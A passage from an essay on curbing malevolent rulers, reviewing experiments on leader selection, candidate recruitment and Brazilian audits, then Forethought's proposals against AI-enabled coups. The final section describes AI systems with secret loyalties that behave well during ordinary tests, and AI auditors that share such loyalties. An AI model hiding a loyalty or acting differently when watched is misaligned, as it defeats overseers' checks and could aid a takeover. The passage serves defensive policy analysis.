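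Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, in *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020), tried a similar system on 864 students in groups of six. Everyone answered 30 general-knowledge questions. In a third of the groups the top scorer became leader, in another third the researchers drew the leader at random from the top three scorers, and in the rest from all six members.

The leader then chose one of four ways to pay the group. The default gave the leader 220 units of money and each follower 190, and a generous option gave everyone 210. A selfish leader could take 270 and leave each follower 130, or take 370 and leave each of them 10.

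Berger and colleagues expected that winning outright would confirm overconfident people's belief that they were exceptional and lead them to take more for themselves. They measured overconfidence by how far students overestimated their own scores. In their statistical model, a clearly overconfident leader had a 42.3% chance of choosing a selfish option after winning outright, but only 10.2% after being chosen by lot from the top three.

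The other leaders did the opposite. The numbers below combine the paper's counts for overconfident leaders with totals that follow from its regression results.

| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders who were selfish | Other leaders who were selfish | All leaders who were selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lottery among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
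| Lottery among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

The lottery changed which leaders were selfish but hardly changed how many were. Berger and colleagues treat the underconfident leaders as outside their question because they define hubris as the abuse of power by overconfident people. But a follower who gets 10 units is no better off if the leader was underconfident about his quiz score.

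The lottery also selected leaders who had performed less well. Those drawn from the top three had answered about 3.5 more questions correctly than their followers, compared with about 7 more for leaders who won outright.

This experiment tested how winning affects a leader, not whether competition brings worse people to power. The earlier calculation about a million competitors shows roughly how a lottery could affect selection. If the correlation between D and success is 0.3, drawing the winner at random from the top 100 instead of taking the top scorer would lower the expected D only from 1.46 to 1.19 standard deviations above average. Drawing from the whole population would bring it down to the average, but would usually produce a ruler of ordinary ability. If a contest tends to weed out malevolent people, replacing it with a lottery would make the winner more malevolent on average.

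### Encouraging better people to run

In Caselli and Morelli's model, voters can end up with bad politicians because good people don't run, so another possible remedy is to encourage better candidates to stand. Gulzar and Khan (2024), in *Good Politicians*, tested whether a different appeal would attract them. Before elections to new village councils in Pakistan, their team held meetings with 9,310 randomly chosen citizens in 192 villages. In 72 villages they encouraged people to run to help the community, and in another 72 they emphasised the respect and status of office. In the remaining 48 they only explained how to run.

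About 2.1% of the people who heard the message about status ran for office. Those who heard the message about helping the community were 1.8 percentage points more likely to run and 1.2 points more likely to be on the council after the election. A year later, the researchers compared the councils' budgets with what villagers said they wanted. The gap was 13% smaller in villages that heard the community message than in those that heard the status message.

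Some of the difference in candidacy probably arose because the status message discouraged people from running. Compared with villages that received only information, the candidacy rate was 1 point higher with the community message and 0.9 points lower with the status message, though either difference on its own could plausibly be due to chance.

The community message worked when the team delivered it at a public meeting, but had no detectable advantage when people heard it only in private. If it had worked just by reminding kind people that they would like to help, it should have worked in private too. Perhaps neighbours at the meetings urged suitable people to run, or candidates felt bound by what everyone had heard about the purpose of the job. In the second case, public expectations rather than better character would explain part of the improvement.

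Gulzar and Khan also recognise that selfish people may hide their motives by talking about helping others, which a manipulative candidate can easily do. Such a candidate is probably easier to expose in a village where people have known him for years than in a national campaign, so the results may not carry over to higher office. Budgets that match what people want are good evidence that politicians are responsive, but weaker evidence that they aren't malevolent.

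### Auditing people in office

Brazil's random audits offer evidence on restraining politicians after they take office. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities on their first audit with municipalities that had been audited before. Because a lottery chose the municipalities, the two groups should otherwise have been alike. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited group.

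An audit can change how mayors behave in office by making them more afraid of voters or of prosecution. It can also change who holds office, by leading voters to replace a corrupt mayor or encouraging more honest people to run. Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the fall in corruption.

Other findings support this explanation. An audit made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, about 20% more likely. According to *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, this effect occurred mostly in municipalities with a judiciary district. Corruption also fell by 7.5% in municipalities that had local radio and an audited neighbour. Mayors there had probably heard about the audit and thought they might be audited next.

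The 72% is less certain than the 8% because the lottery directly supports the total effect, but dividing that effect requires a model of how mayors and voters make decisions. The researchers checked whether mayors had merely learned to hide corruption better and found no support for that.

An 8% reduction is modest, since auditors found that an average of 30% of the money they examined had not gone where it was meant to. However, the municipalities in the comparison group also knew that auditors might come. The 8% is therefore the effect of having already been audited, and the whole programme may have prevented more corruption.

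In simulations based on the model, raising the legal costs of corruption by 10% reduced corruption by 9.8%, whereas changing candidates' education or occupations had only modest effects. Choosing better politicians can still matter. Avis and colleagues cite a study of American governors by Aruoba and others, which estimated that the prospect of re-election increased the share of first-term governors who worked hard by 13 percentage points. It also found that the share of good governors rose by 8 points between first and second terms, because voters kept more of the good ones.

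Replacing the person in charge may also do little about the people below him. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied the same Brazilian audits and found short-run improvement only in managerial practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. This surprised them because the audits do remove corrupt politicians from office.

### Which safeguards would survive AI?

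A Brazilian mayor has reason to fear the federal police because they don't work for him. If a ruler's own AI systems did the work of police, prosecutors and auditors, an audit could expose everything he had stolen without putting him at risk. Elections and screening have the same weakness, since they only work if someone can make a ruler leave or keep a candidate out of office.

Screening would therefore have to happen before anyone gained that much power. Althaus and Baumann consider it especially valuable for people whose feedback would guide a transformative AI system. A company could require a test for that job, but it would be much harder to make the company's founder take one, or to remove him if he failed.

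Forethought's April 2025 proposals are mostly meant to stop anyone from reaching that position. Some concern the documents that companies write to describe how their AI should behave and then use to train it. Forethought wants these documents to require AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around security or build a secret loyalty into an AI system. It also wants military command arranged so that no single person can direct enough AI systems to stage a coup, for instance by requiring several senior officials to approve an order.

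In 2025 companies already trained their AI systems to refuse some harmful requests, but they hadn't designed the rules with coups in mind. Rules against helping with a coup are hard to write because many steps towards one look innocent. Lobbying is legal, and a programmer has to find a security flaw before he can fix or exploit it. Forethought therefore recommends that companies also keep records of how people use AI and look for suspicious patterns over many sessions.

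A chief executive might get around the rules by using a version of the AI without restrictions. Forethought wants security that works even against the most senior insiders. Different teams could control different stages of development, and several people could review all the code. A company could also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that others could tell if somebody later altered the model.

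The plan also includes oversight of developers. Companies would tell employees, officials, outside auditors and legislators from all major parties what their systems can do and how people are using them. Auditors would need access to the training data and the models' inner workings, because an AI system with a secret loyalty might behave perfectly during ordinary tests. Forethought also recommends protecting whistleblowers.

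Armies and governments would buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one company's hidden loyalties could not affect all of them. This works only if the suppliers are about equally advanced. If one project were far ahead, nobody else might be able to check its work, and its own AI auditors might share the loyalty they were looking for. Forethought therefore opposes merging AI development into a single project unless other risks make it necessary. It accepts that a merger could reduce dangerous racing between companies and make the technology harder for foreign governments to steal.

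These protections would obstruct a frightened idealist as well as a sadist, so nobody has to judge a leader's character. That is a considerable advantage because tests of malevolence are so poor. But when a takeover is harder, fewer people are willing to try, and those who are have higher D on average, as in the earlier example with 20 potential plotters. The protections could therefore make takeovers much rarer without making the remaining ones any less cruel.

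Forethought says it is very uncertain which rules would work best, and that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections. Some would be harder to remove. For example, a government can't change the terms of a supplier's contract on its own, and a chief executive has little excuse to abolish a security measure that barely slows researchers down.

Forethought hopes that even powerful people will support these protections while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, because any of them could end up as a victim. That is a good reason for most politicians and companies to agree early. It's a weaker reason for the head of a company that is already well ahead, who may expect to be the one able to seize power.
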